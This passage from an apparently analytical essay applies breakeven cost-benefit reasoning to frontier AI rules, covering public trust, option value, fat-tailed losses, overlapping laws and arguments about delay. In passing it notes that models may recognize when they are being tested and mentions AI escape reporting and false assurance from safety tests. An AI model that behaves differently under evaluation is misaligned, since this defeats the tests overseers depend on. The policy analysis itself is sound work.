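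If a delay costs $50 billion, the rule would have to lower the chance of that delay by 8 percentage points. A rule might do this by giving officials enough information to fix the specific problem instead of restricting everything. But nobody has evidence for either figure, and some backlashes are justified. If the accident shows that the models are more dangerous than people thought, slowing down may be the right response, and a rule that prevents it would do harm.

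### What the remainder comes to per person

Analysts cannot measure trust well enough to subtract it from the cost, but the breakeven method can show how much it would have to be worth. The analyst takes the cost C, subtracts the measured side benefits B and whatever safety benefit S the reader accepts, and divides the remainder by the population N:

required value per person = (C − B − S) / N

A remainder of $1 billion a year is about $3 for each of the about 340 million US residents. The table shows the most demanding case for each rule, in which the rule prevents no catastrophes and has no other measured benefits.

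| Rule | Yearly cost | Required value per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $10 million | 3 cents |
| Testing | $200 million | 59 cents |
| Security | $2 billion | $5.88 |
| Wait | $100 billion | $294 |

A reader who accepts some safety benefit can justify the testing rule with a smaller gain in trust. If the rule prevents $30 million of ordinary faults and removes a tenth of a $1 billion expected loss, the gain in trust has to cover the remaining $70 million, or 21 cents per person. Counting a gain in trust also lowers the safety benefit required. Against the same expected loss, the rule would normally have to remove 20 percent of the risk, but it would have to remove only 10 percent if peace of mind were worth 30 cents to each resident, or about $100 million in total.

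Any cost looks small when divided among 340 million people, so it helps to ask who would benefit. In Germany, 28 percent of people knew of the AI Act. If the same share of Americans had heard of a rule, a cost of $3 per resident would equal almost $11 for each person the rule could reassure. The analyst also has to subtract the losses of people who dislike the rule. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent said the government does too little to regulate AI and 13 percent said it does enough. If everyone in the larger group would pay $5 a year for a rule and everyone in the smaller group would pay $5 to avoid it, the average would be about $3.

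### Would people pay $3?

No survey seems to have asked Americans how many dollars they would pay for frontier AI rules. The nearest is a survey of 2,036 people by the nonprofit Fathom. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that respondents rated 20 principles for AI, then saw them again with trade-offs attached, such as legal risks for companies or higher costs for taxpayers. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, support for accountability and verification held up. But support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent when it would require the United States to give up some control. The phrase "increased costs for taxpayers" gives no amount, so people who accept it might have 50 cents or $500 in mind.

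Many people might well say yes to $3, but their answer would be hard to interpret. Survey respondents do not have to hand over the money, and $3 is so little that they may agree just to express approval. People might also offer $3 for each of a hundred worthy rules but be unwilling to pay $300 for all of them. In an American survey from the early 1990s, people offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and about $88 to save 200,000, which suggests that they wanted to support a good cause and hardly considered how much good their money would do.

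Researchers could check for this in a survey on AI rules by offering one group a rule that halves a stated risk and another group a rule that cuts it by 5%. If both groups would pay the same amount, that amount could not be used as a measure of safety. In *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem by asking Swedes to value eight measures that protect vulnerable road users. They wanted to see whether the price depended on the measure itself and on whether it was a public or a private good. For AI, researchers could describe two rules that reduce the risk equally, one with public reports and one with confidential inspections. Any extra people would pay for the rule with public reports would be a rough estimate of what reassurance is worth to them.

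### Gains that should not be counted

Without a comparison like that, the survey answers would include the value of safety itself. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, lowering one person's risk of death by about 1 in 3 million is worth $3. If someone offers $3 because they think a rule will make them that much safer, none of that $3 is for trust. If the analyst has already counted the lives that the rule saves, adding the $3 counts them again. Backlash can also be counted twice if the loss L already includes the economic disruption that follows a catastrophe.

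People may also feel safer because of a false belief. A Californian might have worried less because they thought SB 53 required companies to report any serious escape by an AI system, until the state decided that the hack of Hugging Face did not qualify. The relief was real, but most people would not knowingly pay for comfort that depends on a mistake, and such comfort could make them less careful. A sensible test is whether people would still value the rule after reading an accurate description of it. Surveys could include that description, but respondents would then know far more about the rule than the public does, so the result would overstate how much reassurance the rule provides.

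Finally, a company's gain from being trusted is often another company's loss. If a bank moves a $10 million contract to a developer that publishes its test results, the developer's revenue rises by $10 million, but society gains only the extra value the bank gets from the new product. The safety calculation already covers any reduction in risk from the switch. People who start using AI because of a rule also benefit, but by less than their spending suggests, because they were close to doing without it. If a rule led a million hesitant people to use AI and each gained $20 a year beyond the price, the benefit would be $20 million a year, a tenth of the cost of the testing rule.

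## How should the value of keeping options open be counted?

A yearly comparison of costs and losses leaves out option value as well as public trust. Option value is the economists' term for what it is worth to keep a decision open when it cannot be undone, since people often know more a year or two later. Both sides of the argument about AI rules can claim it, because a rule might stop a company from taking an irreversible step, while waiting to pass the rule leaves legislators free to write a better one.

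### Where the idea comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it is worth undeveloped. A landowner who waits can still build later, whereas building now is irreversible. If information about the land's value will arrive in the meantime, waiting is worth more than a comparison of average outcomes suggests. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied this reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company can wait to see whether the price of its product rises before it pays for a factory it could not resell.

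The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains that option value arises only when three conditions hold. The outcome must be uncertain, at least one choice must be hard to reverse, and people must be able to learn something before they choose again, since otherwise they gain nothing by waiting.

In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it cannot take back once others have copied them. Publishing would bring $5 billion of benefits in the first year. After that, there is a 90 percent chance that the model proves harmless and brings another $20 billion, and a 10 percent chance that it proves dangerous and does $100 billion of damage. Tests will show whether the model is harmless or dangerous by the end of the first year.

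Publish now: 5 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = $13 billion

Wait, then publish only if harmless: 0.9 × 20 = $18 billion

Waiting is worth $5 billion more than publishing now, because it avoids an expected loss of $10 billion and gives up only the first year's $5 billion. An analyst who compared publishing now only with never publishing would miss this and recommend publishing, since the first is worth $13 billion and the second is worth nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) derive the general rule for such choices in *Quasi-Option Value*. Going ahead immediately is right only if the benefit during the waiting period exceeds the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The later $20 billion does not affect the choice, since the developer can have it either way.

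The $10 billion is the value of the test results to a developer who waits, and the $5 billion is that value minus the benefits lost during the wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, treats the environmental and business versions of option value as equivalent, but OECD cites later work that separates these two amounts. An analyst who credits the wait with the full $10 billion leaves out the benefits users lost by going without the model for a year.

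The answer also depends on how quickly the tests produce results. Suppose the tests settle the question within the year with probability q, and the developer publishes anyway if they do not. Waiting is then worth 8 + 10q billion dollars, which beats publishing now only if q is more than one half.

### Releases that nobody can take back

In this example, a rule that makes the developer wait for test results before publishing the weights preserves the option to keep a dangerous model private. The same reasoning applies to theft, because a government cannot recall stolen weights either. If it waits for proof that a model is dangerous before acting, the proof may arrive after the weights have been published or stolen.

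*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws a similar lesson from the early internet. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Researchers had been warning about weak security since the 1970s, but policymakers responded to single incidents instead of fixing the design. By the early 2000s so many companies and users relied on the network that it was too late to secure its foundations.

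Waiting for evidence can also benefit the people who hold it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments which demand too much proof will systematically neglect some risks. They point out that calls for better evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. AI developers know more about their models than anyone else, and some of them would profit from a delay.

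### Laws that nobody repeals

Option value can equally favor waiting to regulate. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that a pollution rule may force companies to buy equipment they cannot resell. A government that adopts the rule early gives up the chance to discover that the equipment was unnecessary. In his simplest model, the harm from pollution changes unpredictably over time and none of the policy's cost is recoverable. The benefits then have to exceed the cost by a factor of:

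γ / (γ − 1)

If the harm has no upward or downward trend, γ depends only on the discount rate, r, and on σ, which measures how much the harm fluctuates from year to year:

γ = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2r/σ²)

With a discount rate of 4 percent and yearly fluctuations of 20 percent, γ is 2, so the benefits have to be twice the cost. With fluctuations of 40 percent, they have to be almost four times the cost. A security rule that would otherwise have to remove 20 percent of a risk to break even would have to remove 40 percent if the factor of two applied.

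Politics can make a law harder to reverse than equipment costs do. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility together often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that companies reorganize around regulation, sometimes in ways that small adjustments cannot later undo. For example, if a licensing law drove small developers out of business, repealing it would not bring them back. Legislators who have passed a weak law may also feel they have dealt with AI and move on.

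A rule can also prevent people from learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means finding out what a technology does by building and using more of it. They judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because larger models had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. Their point about learning is fair, but the lack of significant harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a gamble with a 10 percent chance of disaster turns out well 90 percent of the time.

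### Which mistake is harder to undo?

Pindyck's result is strongest for a policy that commits society to its full cost forever. He acknowledges that this assumption may be extreme, and it fits some AI rules badly. For example, most of the cost of a reporting rule is staff time, which companies stop paying for when the rule ends. If legislators wait a year to pass such a rule, they save one year's cost and lose one year's protection, so the ordinary breakeven threshold already gives the right answer. Pollution also builds up gradually in his model, so a short delay does limited damage. A short delay in regulating AI could do more, because a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon.

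Rebuilding data centers is a better fit. Suppose that a security rule would make five companies spend $1 billion each on rebuilding, and that there is a 30 percent chance that thieves could do serious harm with the companies' models. The government will know within a year whether the danger is real. If it acts now, the expected waste is:

0.7 × $5 billion = $3.5 billion

If it waits and the danger is real, the weights stay exposed for a year. Acting now is better if the expected cost of that exposure is more than $3.5 billion divided by 0.3, or about $11.7 billion. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, the breakeven point is about a 1.2 percent chance that theft would cause it during the year.

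Some laws are also easier to reverse than others. A new president ended the Commerce Department's reporting proposal by revoking the order behind it, but only a legislature can repeal a statute.

How fast people learn depends on what they have to do to learn it. Fisher and Hanemann contrast drilling for oil, where a company has to sink some wells to find out whether there is any, with research on medicinal plants, which biologists can do without cutting down the forest. They add that even when people can learn only by going ahead, they may learn most of what they need to know from a small first step. An AI developer can offer a model through its own servers, watch how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It would learn more by publishing the weights, because outsiders could then modify the model freely, but it could not withdraw them afterward. The case for delaying publication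 of the weights is therefore much stronger than the case for delaying all use of the model.

The theory is clearest when a choice is all or nothing, but most rules can be more or less strict. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that some of the results change when people can choose how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favors caution in more situations than economists generally recognize, but not in every situation.

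### What a warning is worth

A reporting rule can give officials options by telling them about a danger while they can still deal with it. Suppose that the rule costs $50 million a year, five times the figure used earlier for reporting. It might reveal a hazard with an expected loss of $50 billion, such as a 5 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which the government could remove by spending $10 billion. Finding the hazard and responding to it gains $40 billion, so the rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a discovery, P, satisfies:

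P × ($50 billion − $10 billion) > $50 million

P > 0.125 percent

That is a chance of 1 in 800. If the rule cost only $10 million, a chance of 1 in 4,000 would be enough.

The government could not get the same benefit by spending the $10 billion without a warning. If the chance of the hazard is 0.125 percent, spending $10 billion on it prevents an expected loss of only $62.5 million. Responding without a warning makes sense only if the chance is above 20 percent. Above that level, the report becomes less valuable as the hazard becomes more likely, because the government should respond even without a warning. If the hazard is 90 percent likely, a perfectly reliable report is worth $1 billion, because there is a 10 percent chance that it saves the government from spending $10 billion unnecessarily.

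P has to be the chance that a report makes a difference, which is lower than the chance that a company reports the hazard. The government has to act on the report, it must not have learned of the hazard in time by other means, and it must still be able to respond. If each of these conditions holds half the time, the yearly chance that companies report such a hazard has to be at least 1 percent. The second condition fails if the developer would have described the danger in its own published test results anyway, and the third may fail if the danger comes from a model whose weights are already public.

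The threshold for P also depends on how well the response works. If the $10 billion removes only half of the hazard, the gain falls to $15 billion and P has to be 0.33 percent. If it removes only a fifth, the response isn't worth making, so the warning has no value. False alarms also raise the threshold. If there is a 0.2 percent chance each year that a misleading report leads the government to spend $10 billion for nothing, the expected waste is $20 million a year, and P has to be 0.175 percent even when the response removes the whole hazard.

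Other reporting systems give some reasons for caution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that few people report bad reactions to vaccines even when reporting is mandatory. It also cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, though it expects the benefits to be far larger. An AI reporting system that cost $200 million a year would need a P of 0.5 percent to break even.

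Developers' own tests have already found dangerous capabilities, so a 1 in 800 chance of a report about a serious hazard is easy to believe. It is harder to believe that officials would learn of the hazard only from the report and then spend $10 billion in response.

### Rules that leave room to change

Legislators can keep more options open by writing rules that change as they learn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends policies that generate evidence. For incident reporting, it favors starting with a list of harms narrow enough for officials to handle the reports, then reviewing those reports often and updating the list. The review is essential because a narrow list will miss some harms, as California's definition missed the hack of Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues agree that regulation should first help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they propose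 15 regulatory goals to achieve this. Rules like these make sense early because legislators can drop them with little loss and can use the results to decide on more expensive ones.

A legislature could also pass an expensive rule now but apply it only once models reach a specified capability. A security rule that costs $2 billion a year and starts immediately costs $10 billion over five years. If models only become dangerous at the start of the fourth year, a rule that starts then costs $4 billion and gives the same protection. In practice the saving would be smaller, because companies need time to rebuild their data centers, so the trigger has to come well before the danger. Someone also has to detect the capability, which is harder if models can recognize when they are being tested.

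Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a limit on how much companies can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Companies may go slower without penalty. In their model, this policy gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what a company has learned or how much it stands to gain. The company cares more about the gains and less about the harm than society does, so if even the company wants to go slower than the limit, it has probably seen something worrying, and slowing down is good for society too. The proof does not determine where to set the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how a government would monitor and enforce it.

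Expiry dates make a bad rule easier to end, since legislators have to vote to keep it. But a useful rule can also lapse because legislators are deadlocked or busy, so companies may put off expensive precautions until they know whether the rule will survive. Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that investment is especially sensitive to risk when companies cannot get their money back, so a government that wants them to invest needs stable and credible policies. Suppose a company rebuilds a data center with security that could last ten years, but the rule expires after three and nobody needs the security after that. Each year of use then costs about three times as much. Expiry dates therefore suit reporting rules better than strict security rules.

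*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests delaying a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate this with a law requiring permission to export the weights of models that would greatly help a novice engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models for $10,000 or less, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent each. Developers would also have a reason to build the test, because they would know that companies would need it.

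They acknowledge that the dangerous models might arrive before the test does. This is a serious weakness in their example, because a later law cannot undo the export of model weights. Legislators could reduce the problem by having the rule take effect when the cheap test or strong evidence of the dangerous capability appears, whichever comes first. Even with a 1 percent error rate, people may still have to check the test's results. If one model in a thousand is dangerous, the test would raise about ten false alarms for every dangerous model it found.

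### Why option value is not an extra benefit

Fisher and Hanemann explain that if an analysis of a rule's costs and benefits already accounts for what people will learn, it is a mistake to add a further sum for option value. The $40 billion gain in the reporting example is a reduction in the expected loss from catastrophe. If the analyst has already credited the rule with the catastrophes that officials prevent by acting on reports, adding the $40 billion counts them twice. Hanemann also shows that option value cannot exceed the value of the information. Anyone who claims $1 billion of option value for a rule should therefore be able to say what officials might learn and what they would do differently.

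Little evidence exists on how large option value usually is. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about what the forests were worth mattered considerably more. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup. No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI rules.

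The sound way to include option value is to compare whole strategies. Suppose a testing rule costs $200 million a year and legislators are planning for five years. There is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents $600 million of expected losses each year. Otherwise it prevents nothing. After the first year, everyone will know whether the danger is real.

| Strategy | Expected net benefit over five years |
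|---|---|
| Never pass the rule | $0 |
| Pass it now and keep it for all five years | $500 million |
| Wait a year, then pass it only if the danger is real | $800 million |
| Pass it now, then repeal it after a year if the danger is not real | $900 million |

Passing the rule now is best if legislators would really repeal it, but waiting is better by $300 million if they would not. These figures assume that the evidence arrives whether or not the rule exists. If the evidence can come only from tests the rule requires, legislators who wait a year learn nothing. Passing a permanent rule a year late is then worth $400 million, which is less than passing it now would be worth, even if they could never repeal it.

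## When does the calculation mislead?

A breakeven calculation can support a bad rule even when the arithmetic is correct. For example, an analyst who adds option value to losses already counted as prevented counts the same benefit twice. Analysts can easily make several other mistakes with frontier AI, because the possible losses are enormous and few people agree on the probabilities. Opponents of regulation can also use the method. A rule that passes the breakeven test may still be a poor choice.

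### Losses large enough to justify anything

The breakeven risk reduction is C divided by L, so it shrinks toward zero as L grows. If the loss is $3.4 quadrillion, a program costing $1 million a year only has to lower the yearly risk by 1 in 3.4 billion. That threshold is the same whether the program is a new test for deception or a set of posters reminding data center engineers to be careful. Nobody can confidently say that the posters would fall short, because people have no feel for the difference between 1 in 3.4 billion and 1 in 3 trillion. Breakeven analysis relies on people to judge whether the required reduction is plausible, and they can't judge that for numbers this small. Shulman and Thornley make a similar objection to the longtermist argument.

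Giving larger catastrophes lower probabilities does not always solve the problem. Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, and consider two ways the probability might fall as the loss grows. The table shows the total expected loss in each case and how much of it a $200 million testing rule would have to remove to break even.

| Largest loss included | Tenfold larger losses are 1/20 as likely | Tenfold larger losses are 1/5 as likely |
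|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion; 20% | $1 billion; 20% |
| $10 trillion | $1.5 billion; 13% | $3 billion; 7% |
| $100 trillion | $1.75 billion; 11% | $7 billion; 3% |
| $1 quadrillion | $1.9 billion; 11% | $15 billion; 1.3% |

In the middle column, the total never exceeds $2 billion, so it hardly matters how large a disaster the analyst includes. In the last column, each new row roughly doubles the total, so the breakeven share depends mostly on the largest disaster the analyst includes. Statisticians call this kind of distribution fat-tailed.

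Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, published a more general result about climate change in 2009. Limited data leave open the possibility that the climate varies much more than the data suggest, which can by itself give the distribution of outcomes a fat tail. Each dollar people lose also hurts more as they get poorer. Weitzman showed that when these two things combine, the value of one extra dollar guaranteed for the future can be infinite. Taken literally, this would justify almost any present sacrifice. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, replied that the result needs special assumptions, including that the harm from losing the last of one's income has no limit. Weitzman suggested capping the loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. For AI, valuing everyone on Earth at $10 million each gives a cap of about $80 quadrillion, which is far too high to help.

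A better response is to report results for mid-sized losses, such as $1 trillion and $10 trillion, where people can still judge whether the required reduction is plausible. Against a $10 trillion loss with a 0.1 percent baseline, a testing rule has to remove 2 percent of the risk. The $100 billion wait cannot break even at this size and baseline, so its supporters have to defend a particular probability of something close to extinction. That seems fair to me, although an analysis with no extinction figure would leave out the danger that worries many of them most.

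### Ten rules and one risk

Breakeven analysis can mislead when rules that address the same risk are assessed separately. Suppose ten rules each cost $1 billion a year, and all aim to prevent the same $10 trillion catastrophe. To break even, each must lower the catastrophe's yearly probability by 0.01 percentage points. If the baseline risk is 0.05 percent a year, that is a fifth of the risk, which a good rule might well remove. But together the ten rules must lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, twice the baseline risk. Ten agencies could each publish a reasonable analysis of one rule, yet if a government adopted all ten, the costs would exceed the benefits even if the rules eliminated the risk.

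Testing each rule against the risk that the others leave behind avoids this. If every rule removes 30 percent of the remaining risk, the first is worth $1.5 billion a year, the second $1.05 billion and the third only $735 million, so the government should stop after two. All ten would cost $10 billion and be worth about $4.9 billion.

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed AI laws that cover some of the same companies. For New York's law, the baseline should be the risk that remains with California's law in force. The cost should be only what New York's law adds, which is less than its full cost because a developer can reuse much of what it wrote for California. An analyst has to make both adjustments, since adjusting only the risk makes the law look too expensive and adjusting only the cost makes it look too easy to justify.

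### Rules that raise the risk

A simple breakeven test assumes that the worst a rule can do is waste money. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for early work on the dangers of advanced AI, lists many ways in which a pause in AI development could do greater harm. He warns that work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends. Badly designed rules could also produce "safety theater", in which filling out forms crowds out work on the real dangers.

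A small amount of relocation can undo a rule. Suppose a rule lowers the risk from the companies it covers by 10 percent, but drives some development to rivals that are three times as dangerous. If m is the share of development that moves, the total risk compared with before is:

0.9 × (1 − m) + 3 × m

This is greater than 1 when m is above about 5 percent. If the rivals are only twice as dangerous, about 9 percent has to move. However, a company doesn't necessarily escape a law by moving its offices. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to every provider with a general-purpose model on the European market. Relocation is therefore a more serious objection to a long pause, which a developer might avoid by moving its research, than to a duty to publish test results.

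False assurance is a greater concern for testing. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each safety test 90 percent of the time, and a system with a 20 percent chance passes 80 percent of the time. If a developer initially thinks its system is equally likely to be either one, five passes in a row raise the chance that it is the safer one only from 50 to 64 percent. A developer who took five passes as proof of safety might release a system it would otherwise have withheld. The tests are still useful in the model because they are better at identifying systems that are clearly terrible.

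The breakeven test can include the chance of harm. Suppose a rule raises the yearly risk by i with probability h, and otherwise lowers it by r. It breaks even if:

(1 − h) × r − h × i ≥ C / L

A $200 million testing rule breaks even if it lowers the risk of a $10 trillion loss by an average of 0.002 percentage points. If the rule would normally lower the risk by 0.01 points but might raise it by 0.02, the chance that it raises the risk has to be below about 27 percent. Even if the rule cost nothing, the limit would be 33 percent. So for a cheap rule, the cost matters much less than whether the rule lowers or raises risk on average, and a low breakeven threshold can distract people from that question.

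People can easily imagine almost any rule backfiring, so claims of harm need the same scrutiny as claims of benefit. Someone who predicts that companies will move should be able to say which ones, where they would go, and which part of the law they would escape.

### Lives lost to delay

Opponents can also ask how much risk a delay must remove to make up for the people who die waiting. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He argues that superintelligent AI could cure diseases and reverse aging, which would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average, compared with about 40 now. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases average life expectancy when:

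(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the medical forecast. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

It also compares launching now with never launching, but no mandate in force or in Amodei's outline involves that choice. A waiting period should be evaluated as a delay of months. Roughly 21 million people would die during the four-month delay in Gould and Bostock's forecast. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the delay must lower the chance of human extinction by a little over a quarter of a percentage point to break even on lives. In the earlier example, four months of safety work removed 3 percent of the risk. At that rate, the wait would save lives on balance if the initial risk of extinction were above about 9 percent, compared with a threshold of 0.3 percent when the only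 cost was $300 billion. If better medicine would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be about 0.9 percent.

On these numbers, the wait is worthwhile for someone who thinks the risk is 20 percent but not for someone who thinks it is 0.1 percent. In Bostrom's more detailed models, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. But once a dangerous system exists, researchers can study it directly and may make rapid progress on safety, so in many cases the best choice is to pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

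These models count only people alive today. When a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* had almost no relevance to policy, Bostrom answered that the paper's perspective was not the one he would endorse overall, only part of a more plausible one. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the paper's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* accepts that AI could bring immense gains in health, but only if people first solve the problems of controlling it and coordinating its development. Bengio's reply is the most useful for an analyst because it implies that some of the delay may be necessary to get the health gains at all, and so would not be a cost of the rule.

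### McGinnis's case against regulation

John McGinnis, a law professor, argues more broadly in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) that regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the dangers are neither imminent nor probable, and so would block useful work. He also argues that national rules could give rogue states an advantage and that an international ban would be nearly impossible to verify. He would subsidize AI that poses no existential threat, which would also build up knowledge of the dangers.

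*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes McGinnis, who contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus about existential risk and would postpone regulation until regulators know more. The paper replies that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction when the harm could be irreversible. It also notes that Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor whose criticism of the precautionary principle McGinnis cites, favors a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

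In breakeven terms, McGinnis believes that p is small, that C is large because it includes lost progress, and that the rule might increase the risk. Anyone who accepts all of this should reject the rule. But his argument is mainly about blocking research, which most of the mandates considered here don't do. A regulator can require a developer to test a finished model and report the results without knowing in advance which research is dangerous. Those reports could give regulators the knowledge he wants them to wait for.

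His point about verification is harder to answer. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run, so governments have limited ability to contain it. His subsidies might also be a good idea, but they need their own breakeven test.

### Better than nothing may not be good enough

Breakeven analysis compares a rule with doing nothing, so it doesn't show whether another measure would improve welfare more. Sunstein (2015) writes that it falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis because important variables are missing, but can still test whether a measure would improve social welfare.

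Suppose legislators are considering three versions of a testing rule. The light version costs $50 million a year and removes 8 percent of the risk, the standard version costs $200 million and removes 10 percent, and the strict version costs $600 million and removes 13 percent. The table shows the yearly net benefit of each version when the potential loss is $10 trillion.

| Version | Baseline 0.05% | Baseline 0.1% | Baseline 0.2% |
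|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $350 million | $750 million | $1.55 billion |
| Standard | $300 million | $800 million | $1.8 billion |
| Strict | $50 million | $700 million | $2 billion |

Every version of the rule passes the breakeven test at every baseline risk, but the best version is different at each one. People who disagree about whether the risk is 0.05 or 0.2 percent can agree to adopt some rule and still have good reasons to argue over how strict it should be. Each increase in strictness needs its own test. Moving from the standard version to the strict one costs another $400 million, so at the middle baseline it has to remove at least another 4 percent of the risk to break even, but it removes only 3 percent.

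A good alternative may be a policy outside AI, such as better screening of DNA orders to guard against engineered epidemics. But the comparison has to use money that someone could redirect. Most of the $100 billion cost of a wait is value that customers would lose, so canceling the wait would not give a government $100 billion to spend on vaccines.

### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

All these calculations assume that the analyst can list what might go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is the main weakness of risk analysis for frontier AI. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and what it costs. With AI, some of the worst outcomes may be things nobody has described. People also tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that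 can happen, a mistake known as the Lucretius problem.

Their proposal draws on terrorism insurance. Under a federal program, insurers have had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack has ever happened, but the detailed description gives insurers a definite event whose losses they can estimate.

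Carpenter and colleagues would do this repeatedly for AI. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a nonprofit, would write a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who acts, what the AI systems do and how one event leads to the next. A separate group with experience in insurance would estimate its probability and the damage, and revise its estimates in response to real events. The agency would combine these estimates with earlier ones, publish the story and the results, and start another story. Each round would add an event that had not been imagined before. The writers would not make the estimates themselves because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to believe in it.

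A breakeven calculation can mislead when it includes losses the rule couldn't prevent. Suppose the scenarios considered so far have an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and a testing rule costs $200 million a year. The rule breaks even if it prevents 20 percent of the expected loss. Adding a scenario with a 0.01 percent yearly chance of $5 trillion in damage raises the expected loss by $500 million a year and lowers the breakeven share to about 13 percent. But if testing couldn't prevent the new catastrophe, the rule would still have to prevent $200 million of the original $1 billion.

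I think the stories may be more useful than the probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues pay particular attention to stories in which a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the disaster. An analyst could ask of each one whether a report, a test or better security would have changed what the person or machine did. Arguments about particular events would then replace some of the guesswork about how well a rule works.

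The probabilities are harder to trust, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to check them against. The terrorism exercise asks insurers mainly how much they would lose, which is easier to estimate than how likely the attack is. A vivid story can also seem more probable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. The chance of a bomb at that corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is practically zero, so the estimators have to decide which similar events the story represents. If two stories represent overlapping groups of events, adding their expected losses counts some of the danger twice. The agency also cannot know how many catastrophes its stories have missed. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not remove this uncertainty, but they hope it would reduce both complacency and overreaction, since an implausible fear may look weaker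 once someone has to write down each step.

### Other ways to decide

*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) warns that ignoring catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify could seriously distort an analysis. But decision science has no agreed way to include them, as *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (Legal Planet 2022) notes. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) argues that breakeven analysis works when the uncertainty is bounded. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing more. If the benefits could range from zero to the survival of humanity, and nobody can assign probabilities, breakeven analysis cannot settle whether to adopt the rule.

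Regulators could instead set a limit on acceptable risk, as they do in other dangerous industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

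A 0.1 percent yearly chance that AI kills everyone is ten times the British limit for a single plant. The worried group's estimates of existential risk in Rosenberg and Karger's study come to about 30 times that limit. Even the skeptics' estimate, about 1 in 77,000 a year, is 13 times the level British regulators consider broadly acceptable. By this standard, both groups should want developers to do more.

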